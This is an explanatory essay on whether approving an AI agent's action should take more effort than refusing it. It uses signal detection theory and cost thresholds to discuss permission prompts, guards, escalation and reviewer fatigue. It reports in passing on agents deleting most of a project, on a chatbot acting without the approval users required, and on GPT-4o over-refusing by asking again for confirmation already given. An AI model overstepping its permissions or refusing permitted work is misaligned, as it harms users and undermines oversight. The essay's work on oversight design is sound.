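# Why approving an AI action should take more effort than refusing it

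## What does it mean to make approving harder than refusing?

Many things that AI systems propose take effect only if someone agrees. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files on a person's computer, asks for permission before certain actions. People who help train a chatbot compare its draft answers and record which they prefer. The chatbot itself decides whether to help with each request. In each case, the system's designer has some control over how much work it takes to say yes or no. Software designers have mostly tried to minimize this work. Some people now suggest deliberately adding effort, and adding more to yes than to no, in the hope that people will stop more harmful proposals. The worry is that they will also refuse more harmless ones.

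### A request to delete a directory

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent stops to ask whether it can delete a directory called `old-results`. This pause is an approval prompt. Pressing Enter means yes. To say no, the developer has to move to another option or press a different key. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, describes a similar scene as typical of work with an agent. OpenOxide's *Approval Flow* documents a terminal prompt that ends in "(Y)es/(N)o [Yes]", where the bracket marks yes as the default answer.

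The right answer depends on what `old-results` contains, which the command does not show. Refusing is needless if a program can regenerate the files in a minute, but approving is unsafe if they are the only copy of a year's measurements. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, makes the same distinction between deleting something easy to restore and making an irreversible change.

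The decision has four parts: a proposal, a reviewer, two answers and a rule for silence. The proposal can cover more than it appears to. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent lets users approve a single command, approve the tool for the rest of the session, or refuse and tell the agent to do something else. GitHub warns in its documentation that a user who chooses session-wide approval when asked about deleting one small file also allows the agent to run `rm -rf ./*`, which clears out the current directory, without asking again.

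The reviewer can be a person or an automated system. Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex can review actions themselves or leave that to an automatic reviewer. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions by default in a mode where a second model does most of the reviewing.

Ordinary tools already make refusing an action harder than approving it, once the effort after the keypress is counted. The sample prompt in Anthropic's guide to permissions lists three ways to approve and one way to refuse. Refusing without a comment stops the agent's turn, so the developer must then write something to restart the work. Copilot's refusal option likewise comes with a request for new instructions.

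If the user doesn't respond, an ordinary prompt waits. Claude Code makes an exception for commands that would remove a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, in the two modes that skip most other prompts. The terminal shows a two-minute countdown, and if it runs out, Claude Code denies the deletion and lets the agent continue with something else. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three countdowns have run out in one session, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind without asking.

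### Kinds of friction

Friction is effort that a designer adds to a choice on purpose. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, use the word more narrowly, for resistance that encourages reflection, and exclude mere barriers to use. That builds the benefit into the definition. The wider sense is better for asking whether a given piece of effort does any good. In the case of `old-results`, friction on yes could take at least five forms:

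- Mechanical effort. The developer has to type the directory's name in full before the deletion runs.
- Waiting. The yes option stays inactive for ten seconds.
- Reading. The prompt lists the files in the directory, with their sizes and dates, and yes becomes available at the end of the list.
- Giving a reason. The developer writes a line on why nobody needs the directory any more.
- A second person. A colleague has to agree as well. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported requiring additional human review for high-risk changes.

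Different kinds of added effort affect people differently. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 friction designs from 24 earlier papers and built six of their own for a chatbot. One blurred the model's reply unless the user held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together, which takes both hands. Another made users draft their own answer before the model gave its version. In a study with 24 participants, all six designs increased workload and task time. They kept people involved when the effort went into forming or interpreting the answer, and got in the way when it went into managing the interface. Requiring a developer to type a directory's name could have either effect, because the developer may look at the name or may just copy and paste it.

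Making people wait before they can approve an action could make the agent's proposal look better considered than it was. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's replies. The delay did not change how they worked with the chatbot, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful. These people were waiting for an answer and had nothing to approve, so the result may not carry over to approvals.

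### Unequal effort and three things that resemble it

Approving is harder than refusing if, for example, the developer must type `old-results` to approve but can just press Escape to refuse. A ten-second wait before either answer slows both equally, so it doesn't make approving the harder choice.

An unequal default concerns what happens when nobody answers. Claude Code's countdown ends in a denial, but a developer at the keyboard can still approve easily. The word "default" is also used more loosely for the option already selected on the screen, like the bracketed "[Yes]" above. A preselected option belongs under effort, since the person still has to press Enter.

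An unequal threshold of evidence means that the reviewer must be surer to approve an action than to refuse it. This threshold can exist without any friction. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell an agent to confirm before deleting files or branches, because pausing does little harm and an unwanted action can do a lot. A developer who reasons this way will want good evidence that `old-results` is no longer needed, even if approving and refusing each take one keypress. How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a wrong approval would be compared with a wrong refusal.

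Unequal information means that the screen shows more of the reasons for one answer than for the other. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, found that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the file system. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, though the script may contain anything. A prompt that gives the name `old-results` but not the contents has the same fault, because the name sounds harmless and the reason to refuse is not shown.

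Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the information shown with a request but not the choice between approving and refusing. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`, which it has filled with raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine by itself. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens. They approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional short prompt, but 24.2% with a screen that quoted the user's original restriction and stated the action's overall effect. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 33.2 seconds. The added information therefore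 made it take more effort to decide, whether the answer was to approve or refuse.

### Better judgement or more refusals

A reviewer can stop more harmful proposals by improving their discrimination, which is how well they tell harmful proposals from harmless ones, or by changing their leaning, which is their general readiness to say yes or no, whatever the proposal. A developer improves discrimination by checking what is in `old-results` before deciding whether to allow its deletion. If the developer instead starts refusing every deletion after a bad week, only their leaning has changed.

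Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise, gives each a number. Let $H$ be the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones that the reviewer also refuses. With $z$ turning a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (so that one half becomes zero),

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

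A larger $d'$ means better discrimination. A positive $c$ means the reviewer leans towards yes, and a negative $c$ means they lean towards no. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same two measures for people who check AI output, and defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

The counts from Hossain and colleagues show why it helps to separate better judgement from reluctance to approve. They give a $d'$ of about 1.26 and a $c$ of 0.75 for the conventional prompt, and 1.77 and 0.19 for the fullest screen. (These figures are rough because they pool all the decisions made on each screen.) With the fullest screen, people judged better and were also less ready to approve. Suppose instead that making the yes key harder to press raised refusals of harmful requests to the same level, about 76%, without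 improving anyone's judgement. By the same formula, people would needlessly refuse about 29% of harmless requests, compared with 14% on the fullest screen.

Habituation and automation bias both lead reviewers to check requests less carefully. Habituation is the decline of attention to a prompt that someone has seen many times. A reviewer only glances at the hundredth deletion request, which may be the one that deletes the measurements. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against reading a long run of approvals as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. La Rosa and Beretta warn that people can also become habituated to badly designed friction. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. Because it depends on who is proposing the action and not on repetition, it can affect even the first prompt, when a developer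 assumes that the agent had a good reason to pick that directory.

An override is a human decision that goes against a machine's recommendation or warning. Refusing the agent's deletion overrides the agent, but if a separate safety model has flagged the deletion, approving it is also an override. Making it laborious to override the agent therefore pushes people towards approving the deletion, while making it laborious to override the safety model pushes them towards refusing it.

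### Fail-safe defaults

The idea that permission should require a positive act is much older than AI agents. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access unless some explicit condition grants it. They credited this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier.

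Their argument depended on how people discover mistakes. Any large system has cases that its designers did not think through. If the rules list what to permit, a forgotten case is refused, and somebody soon complains. If they list what to forbid, the same case is allowed, and the mistake may go unnoticed because everything appears to work. Similarly, wrongly refusing to delete `old-results` leaves the disk full, which the developer sees at once, while wrongly deleting it may go unnoticed until someone needs the data.

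Under this principle, silence means refusal, so the directory should stay if the reviewer is away or the reviewing software crashes. The principle does not require approval to take effort, and a prompt that denies on silence and approves on a single key satisfies it completely. Two of the other principles bear more directly on effort, one favoring more of it and the other less. Separation of privilege recommends two keys held by different parties where feasible, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, which is friction in the form of a second person. Psychological acceptability requires protection to be easy to use, so that people routinely apply it correctly.

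### Who says yes to what

The same vocabulary covers three settings, though the reviewer and the object of the yes change.

| Setting | Reviewer | A yes | A no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Usually the user | The action runs | The agent stops or tries something else |
| Training a model | A paid or volunteer rater | The rater prefers the answer that helps | The rater prefers the answer that declines |
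| User's request | The model | The model helps | The model declines |

When a chatbot is trained, a rater sees two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting what raters would favour. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters favour refusals for a reason unrelated to harm, such as a short refusal being quicker to check, the chatbot can learn the same preference from the scores. Saltzer and Schroeder's reassurance is weaker here, because no user is present to complain when a rater wrongly prefers a refusal.

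When the model is the reviewer, a needless refusal is called over-refusal in the literature. The model's tendency to approve or refuse comes from its training and instructions, and clicks and waiting times have no obvious counterpart inside it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the two measures above to a language model's decisions about when to act, without referring to effort. So when people say a model finds it hard to say yes, they are usually describing a high threshold of evidence or a default of refusing.

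Approving takes more effort than refusing when the user has to supply the evidence for it. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the reviewing model blocks a force push, a command that can overwrite work in a shared code repository. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not lift the block. The user has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch, while leaving the block in place takes no typing. The approval normally covers only that one action.

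## When do the costs of error justify unequal effort?

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful action or refusing a harmless one, and the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. The difference determines how sure a reviewer should be before approving. To justify making approval take more effort than refusal, a designer also needs an argument about what reviewers do when they want to save themselves work.

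### The threshold for saying yes

Let $H$ be the cost of approving a harmful action and $B$ the cost of refusing a harmless one, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. If an action is harmful with probability $p$, approving it has an expected cost of $pH$ and refusing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Approving is the better answer when $pH < (1-p)B$, which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

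Suppose losing the only copy of the measurements in `old-results` would be fifty times as bad as leaving the disk full for an afternoon. Then $H = 50$, $B = 1$ and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A developer who is 95% sure that nobody needs the directory should still refuse.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. At 10 to 1 it is about 9%, and at 1,000 to 1 it is about 0.1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also insists on measuring every cost from the same baseline. A designer who counts the freed disk space both as a gain from approving and as a loss from refusing doubles $B$ and nearly doubles the threshold.

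### Why the threshold is not enough

The threshold justifies requiring more evidence to approve than to refuse. A reviewer who estimates $p$ well and gives full weight to both $B$ and $H$ can apply it when either answer takes a single keypress. Extra effort to approve only makes this reviewer's decisions worse. If each approval takes extra effort $e$, the reviewer approves when $pH + e < (1-p)B$, so the threshold drops to $(B-e)/(B+H)$. With $e = 0.5$, it is about 1% instead of 2%, and once $e$ reaches 1, the reviewer approves nothing.

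So the case for friction depends on the reviewer getting something wrong. Perhaps the reviewer does not bear the whole loss from a mistake. A contractor who will never need the measurements might feel their loss as 10 instead of 50, and would then approve anything with less than a 9% chance of harm. Making each approval take effort worth about 0.78 on the same scale would bring the contractor's threshold back to 2%, much as a tax discourages pollution.

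Unlike a tax, friction raises no money and only uses up people's time. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and the contractor approves the other 990, the charge comes to about 776, while all ten harmful actions together could cost only 500.

Reviewers can also be more exposed to the harms of an approval than to its benefits. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give an invented example of a clinic deciding whether to use AI to read scans. The clinic loses 30 points if the AI causes a clinician to miss a cancer and someone discovers the error, as happens with 80% of such errors. It gains 5 points if the AI leads to the detection of a cancer the clinician would have missed and someone notices the AI's contribution, which happens in only 1% of such cases. With these numbers, the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 but lowers the clinic's own payoff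 to 0.15. A reviewer in that position already has too much reason to refuse, and making approval take more effort would add to it.

### Approving unread, refusing unread, or reading

A reviewer can also find out more before answering. Let $r$ be the cost of reading a request properly, and assume for now that reading always reveals whether the action is harmful. The reviewer then has three options.

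| Option | Expected cost with equal effort | With a charge $e$ on every yes |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes unread | $pH$ | $pH + e$ |
| Say no unread | $(1-p)B$ | $(1-p)B$ |
| Read, then answer | $r$ | $r + (1-p)e$ |

Problems of this shape are familiar in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived one probability below which a doctor should withhold treatment, another above which the doctor should treat at once, and a range between them where a test comes first. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, gives a version for readers who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it. Translated to approvals, Kuhle's rule is to read when

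$$\frac{r}{H} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{B}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and the same values of $B$ and $H$ as before, the reviewer should read requests that appear to have between a 1% and a 50% chance of harm, approving those below that range and refusing those above it without reading them. If $r$ exceeds $BH/(B+H)$, here about 0.98, reading is never worthwhile and the reviewer should use the 2% threshold instead.

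Now make yes harder by having people type or wait. The range for reading becomes

$$\frac{r}{H+e} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{B-e}.$$

A charge of 0.4 for approving a request moves the bottom of the range in which the reviewer reads from a 1.00% chance of harm to 0.99%, and the top from 50% to about 17%. The designer wanted to stop reviewers from approving requests unread, but the charge has little effect on that. Instead, the reviewer now refuses a request with a 30% chance of harm without reading it, where before they would have read it. Reading is less worthwhile because a reviewer who finds a request harmless still incurs the charge for approving it. At a charge of 0.5, the reviewer stops reading altogether.

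Friction that consists of reading works differently. Suppose the reviewer can approve only after going through the list of files. The reviewer then reads every request with less than a 50% chance of harm. This is wasteful for a reviewer whose first impressions are accurate, because reading a request with a 0.2% chance of harm costs 0.5 and saves 0.1. But a reviewer with automation bias might put the chance of harm at 0.5% when it is really 5%. This person would approve without reading on an ordinary prompt, and would still do so with the charge of 0.4. If they had to read the list, they would find out whether the action is harmful instead of relying on their guess.

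Requiring more effort to approve only works up to a point. Once the effort of reading exceeds $B$, refusing without reading is always better than reading, so a prompt that requires ten minutes' study before a trivial edit will mostly lead people to refuse, or to scroll to the bottom without looking. It is better to make reading easier. If a clearer screen cuts $r$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the range in which reading is worthwhile widens to between 0.2% and 90%, without forcing anyone to read.

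Real reading is less reliable. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works out the two cutoffs for a medical test that makes mistakes. On the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused about 76% of harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones. With those rates and $r = 0.1$, Kohn's formulas imply that reading is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is between about 0.6% and 6%. Above 6%, refusing outright is better, because a reviewer who reads will still let through a quarter of the harmful requests. Refusing without reading can therefore be the right response, rather than laziness, when a request looks risky and is hard to check.

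Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort in this way, often without noticing. In their account, explanations in earlier experiments did not reduce people's reliance on an AI's answers because they did not make those answers any easier to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a clearer pattern in an AI reviewer that could look up as many as nine items to check a draft. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine, and it switched from one to the other at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. That reviewer was following the arithmetic in its prompt, though, so the result is a check on the logic more than evidence about people.

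### Discrimination, leaning and the share of harmful requests

Making approval take more effort and requiring reviewers to read the request both reduce unsafe approvals. In signal detection theory, reading can raise discrimination, $d'$, which is the reviewer's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Extra effort that leads reviewers to refuse more requests without reading them shifts their bias, $c$ (positive towards approval), but leaves $d'$ unchanged, because those refusals don't depend on what the requests contain.

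It would be too quick to conclude that only $d'$ matters, because a reviewer's leaning can be wrong. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful. The reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more typical of harmful requests than of harmless ones by a factor of at least $(1-\pi)B/(\pi H)$. In the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, the logarithm of that factor equals $c$ times $d'$, provided that the evidence for both kinds of request follows normal curves of equal width. The best leaning is therefore

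$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)B}{\pi H}.$$

This is zero when $\pi = B/(B+H)$, which is the 2% threshold again. If fewer than 2% of requests are harmful, the reviewer should lean towards approval, even though an unsafe approval is fifty times as bad as a needless refusal. People who argue for friction because the possible disaster is so large tend to leave out how often requests are harmful.

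### The net value of friction

To decide whether a particular piece of friction is worth having, a designer can add up its effects per request:

$$\text{net value} = \pi\,\Delta U\,H \;-\; (1-\pi)\,\Delta R\,B \;-\; t.$$

Here $\Delta U$ is the fall in the rate of unsafe approvals, $\Delta R$ is the rise in the rate of needless refusals, and $t$ is the cost of the time the friction takes.

Suppose that friction cuts unsafe approvals from 60% of harmful requests to 40% and raises needless refusals from 5% of harmless requests to 10%, with $H = 50$ and $B = 1$ as before. (The 60% is plausible, since Hossain and colleagues found 55% with a conventional prompt.) If 1% of requests are harmful, 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones. Friction stops two more of them, which prevents a loss of 100, and causes about 50 more needless refusals, which add a loss of about 50. The net gain is about 50,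 before counting the extra time. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the same friction prevents a loss of 10 but still adds about 50, for a net loss of about 40. Friction breaks even when roughly 0.5% of requests are harmful.

The time that friction adds can easily reverse the favourable result. A gain equivalent to 50 needless refusals over 1,000 requests is a twentieth of a needless refusal per request. If a needless refusal wastes five minutes, the friction has to add less than about 15 seconds per request to leave a net gain.

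In this example, friction mostly changes the reviewer's leaning, $c$, which falls from 0.95 to 0.51, while discrimination rises only from 1.39 to 1.53. With the original discrimination, the best $c$ would be about 0.49 when 1% of requests are harmful and 2.15 when 0.1% are. So friction corrected the reviewer's leaning in the first case, where they started out too ready to approve, but worsened it in the second, where they were already too ready to refuse.

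Friction that only makes people refuse more often can therefore be worthwhile. If discrimination had stayed at 1.39, cutting unsafe approvals to 40% would have raised needless refusals to about 13%. With 1% of requests harmful, the friction would still have produced a net gain of 23 per 1,000 requests, before counting time. But this depends on knowing roughly how common harmful requests are. If a designer assumes 1% when the true share is 0.1%, the friction will do more harm than good. Improving discrimination alone is much safer. If unsafe approvals fell to 40% and needless refusals stayed at 5%, friction would have a positive value at any share of harmful requests, as long as it took little enough time.

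### Asking too often

A designer also has to choose which actions should reach a reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a system that can act alone or pass a decision upwards should escalate when the chance of being wrong, times the cost of being wrong, exceeds the cost of escalating. The higher the cost of asking, the less often a system should ask. In an example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot can repair a fault itself or ask a person first. If a question costs 1, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is less than 82% reliable. That threshold falls to 59% at a cost of 3 and 24% at a cost of 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask.

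Both works treat the cost of a question as fixed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, lets each question make the reviewer worse at answering later ones. The setting is a guard, a program that gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score and then either lets it run or escalates it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, as needing approval or as ones to block, and assigned these costs:

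| Label | Guard lets it run | Guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, if an action is either safe or should be blocked, it is worth escalating when the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. The guard could not sort the actions nearly that well. To catch every dangerous action (those with either of the last two labels), it had to escalate practically all the safe ones too, and the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything.

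That calculation assumes a reviewer who never tires. Turan then supposes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity $K$ and gets steadily less reliable after it. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$q(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - K)\bigr).$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability starts to fall at the 26th review and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer makes the last sixty decisions at 20% reliability, and 57% of the dangerous actions run. If the guard escalates 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones run. The pattern is the same for capacities of 10 and 50. With a capacity of 10, 56% of the dangerous actions run at the best escalation rate, compared with 69% when the guard escalates everything. With a capacity of 50, the figures are 22%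 and 39%.

Asking fewer questions works better because a question about a harmless action makes the reviewer less likely to catch dangerous ones later. Suppose a reviewer is already past capacity and will see 20 more dangerous actions before their reliability reaches its minimum. One more question lowers the chance of catching each of those actions by two percentage points, so on average 0.4 more of them get through. The question is therefore worth asking only if the action it concerns is more than 40% likely to be dangerous, a threshold far above 2%.

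However, Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the result follows from the assumption. If reviewers' reliability did not fall with load, asking them about every action would again let through the fewest dangerous ones. The absolute figures also mean little, because two thirds of the 125 actions are dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than in an ordinary day's work. The labels are also open to dispute. Three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, agreed only moderately about the same actions. The pragmatic persona called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

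*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes repeated approval requests wearing reviewers down until review becomes reflexive. Even reviewers who aren't tired may have reason to check less. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks wait in a queue for human attention. Each minute spent checking one output delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, the team does best to let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unchecked. In the three-option model, a longer queue means a higher $r$. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one test in which escalating selected cases, instead of reviewing everything, raised the detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% with false alarms held at 1%.

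The right remedy also depends on the cause of the decline. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items late in a shift. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because their leaning changes, and remedies based on that finding would not work if their discrimination were falling instead. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, are less sure, because the classic watchkeeping experiments produce too few false alarms for researchers to separate the two explanations. Turan's curve has the same limitation, because it describes only how often dangerous actions are caught. Finding out what happens to real reviewers would require recording their needless refusals as well.

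Turan's tired reviewer errs only by approving, which is reasonable to assume for an ordinary prompt, where yes takes the least work. If no took the least work, the same tiredness would presumably produce needless refusals. This suggests a better argument for unequal effort than the threshold provides, which is that the difference in effort determines which mistake people make when they stop paying attention. An unread no is a less serious mistake than an unread yes only when the request has more than a 2% chance of harm. A prompt that appears for every file edit should therefore keep yes easy, while there is a case for making yes harder on a prompt reserved for deleting data without a backup.

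### When a no can be taken back

People often defend caution on the grounds that approvals, unlike refusals, often cannot be reversed later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires approval for all irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reversible ones such as searching the web. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, add that an early irreversible step limits how an agent can correct later ones.

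The argument fits easily into the threshold. If nobody can undo the action, $H$ is large. If the agent can simply ask again tomorrow, a needless refusal costs a day's delay and not the whole benefit of the action, so $B$ is small. But these are separate facts about a request, and they need not go together. With some invented costs, the approval thresholds look like this:

| | No can be revised ($B = 0.1$) | No is final ($B = 50$) |
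|---|---|---|
| **Yes cannot be undone** ($H = 50$) | 0.2%: deleting the only copy of some data | 50%: sending a bid just before the deadline |
| **Yes can be undone** ($H = 1$) | 9%: editing a file that has a saved earlier version | 98%: cutting off a suspected intruder |

The usual argument covers only cases where a wrong approval does lasting harm and a wrong refusal can be reversed. In the opposite case, an agent might see a machine copying customer records to an unknown address and ask to disconnect it. A wrongly disconnected machine can be reconnected, but if the reviewer wrongly refuses, the records are gone and a later approval will not bring them back. A waiting period before approval does harm here even when the reviewer decides correctly. Medicine has many such cases, since withholding treatment is also a decision, and Pauker and Kassirer recommend treating without a further test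 once the disease is probable enough.

The harm from a refusal can also be hard to see. Lehner and Yeo recall a September 2023 report that found that the robotaxis of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had 94% fewer at-fault accidents in San Francisco than human-driven taxis. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her for about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence, General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere, and about a year later it gave up the business. In principle, the authorities could have reversed their refusal at any time. But if the safety figures were right, the refusal harmed people whom human drivers later injured, and none of them could know that a robotaxi would have spared them. Saltzer and Schroeder's reassurance that somebody soon complains about a wrong refusal does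 not hold when the people harmed cannot tell that the refusal harmed them.

Even where delay is harmless, a refusal can be reversed only if the system provides a way to approve the action later. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this with simulated personnel and server tasks, 120 of them hazardous and 24 safe because the user had supplied the missing information or permission. When they only instructed OpenAI's older model GPT-4o to be careful, it blocked 83% of the hazardous actions but completed just one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19 without the instruction, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. They then moved the checks into separate software that stopped a risky action, reported what was missing and let the task continue once the user supplied it. With this software, the agent blocked 90% of the hazardous actions and completed 22 of the 24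 safe tasks.

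## What happens when approving an agent's action takes one keystroke?

Most agents' prompts make approving an action the easiest response. The harm from inattentive reviewing then depends on how often reviewers stop paying attention and on whether a refusal stops the agent.

### What each answer costs

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of them paused to ask for approval while the agent was working. A few prompts, such as those for ChatGPT's connections to outside services, offered only yes and no. The most common kind of prompt also let the user save a yes for the session or permanently. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets reviewers edit an action before approving it.

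The usual answers differ more in their later effects than in the effort they take at the prompt:

| Answer | Effort now | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | One key | The agent asks again next time |
| Allow for the session | One key, or a move to another option | No more questions about that command or tool until the session ends |
| Always allow | The same | No more questions until the user finds the rule and deletes it |
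| Refuse | One key, or a move to another option | The agent stops or tries another way, and may ask again |
| Refuse with instructions | A sentence or more | The agent follows the instructions, and may ask again |

A saved approval can cover far more than the action on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt in which Codex asks to replace one word in one file and offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` is a general command for editing files in place, a user who picks this answer to correct one word also lets the agent use the command on other files without asking.

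The Claude Code and Copilot prompts described earlier let users save an approval but not a refusal. Someone who wants to refuse the same command every time has to keep refusing it or go to the settings and write a rule. Over a long session, choosing the broadest approval therefore takes the least effort.

Wang and colleagues call the result scope creep, because permissions keep growing and rarely shrink. They found only two products with any support for narrowing permissions during use. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found the same problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. After giving a session access to a folder, they could find no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and kept it.

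They also found that users who chose to be asked for approval were not always asked. With the Claude chatbot's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Users could stop this only by blocking the tool entirely. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the opposite problem. It asked about every action that fell under a permission, and users could not approve anything in advance.

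### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither number proves that people approve without reading, because if 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of all requests.

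Anthropic contrasts these permission prompts with the plans that Claude sometimes presents before starting work. Claude Code users reject 39% of those plans, so they do say no when they have a reason to. But people can reject a safe plan because they want a different one, which makes the difference in rejection rates weak evidence about how carefully they read permission prompts.

Many users avoid even the single keystroke by writing rules that approve actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much, such as "allow any Python program". A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

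Developers report reading permission requests with varying degrees of care. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is a sensible way to divide their attention as long as the prompt makes the dangerous requests obvious.

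Often approval doesn't take even one keystroke, because no prompt appears. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge (some reports involved both). One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Because people file such reports after something has gone wrong, the counts do not show how often automatic approval leads to harm. They do suggest that better-worded prompts would have come too late for most of these users, who had already stopped seeing prompts.

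People can do much better when a prompt is easy to understand and they have not seen many of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to allow or deny every action, each described in plain language, refused 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. That gives a discrimination, $d'$, of about 1.8, slightly better than on the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. However, the two tasks differ, and some of Yan's overreaching actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

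Another group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When overreaching actions then prompted them for a decision, they approved 133 of 199. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and most of what got through was approved by people who had chosen to be asked. Yan recruited some of the group's members separately after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with other groups is not fully randomized.

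### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's evidence includes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

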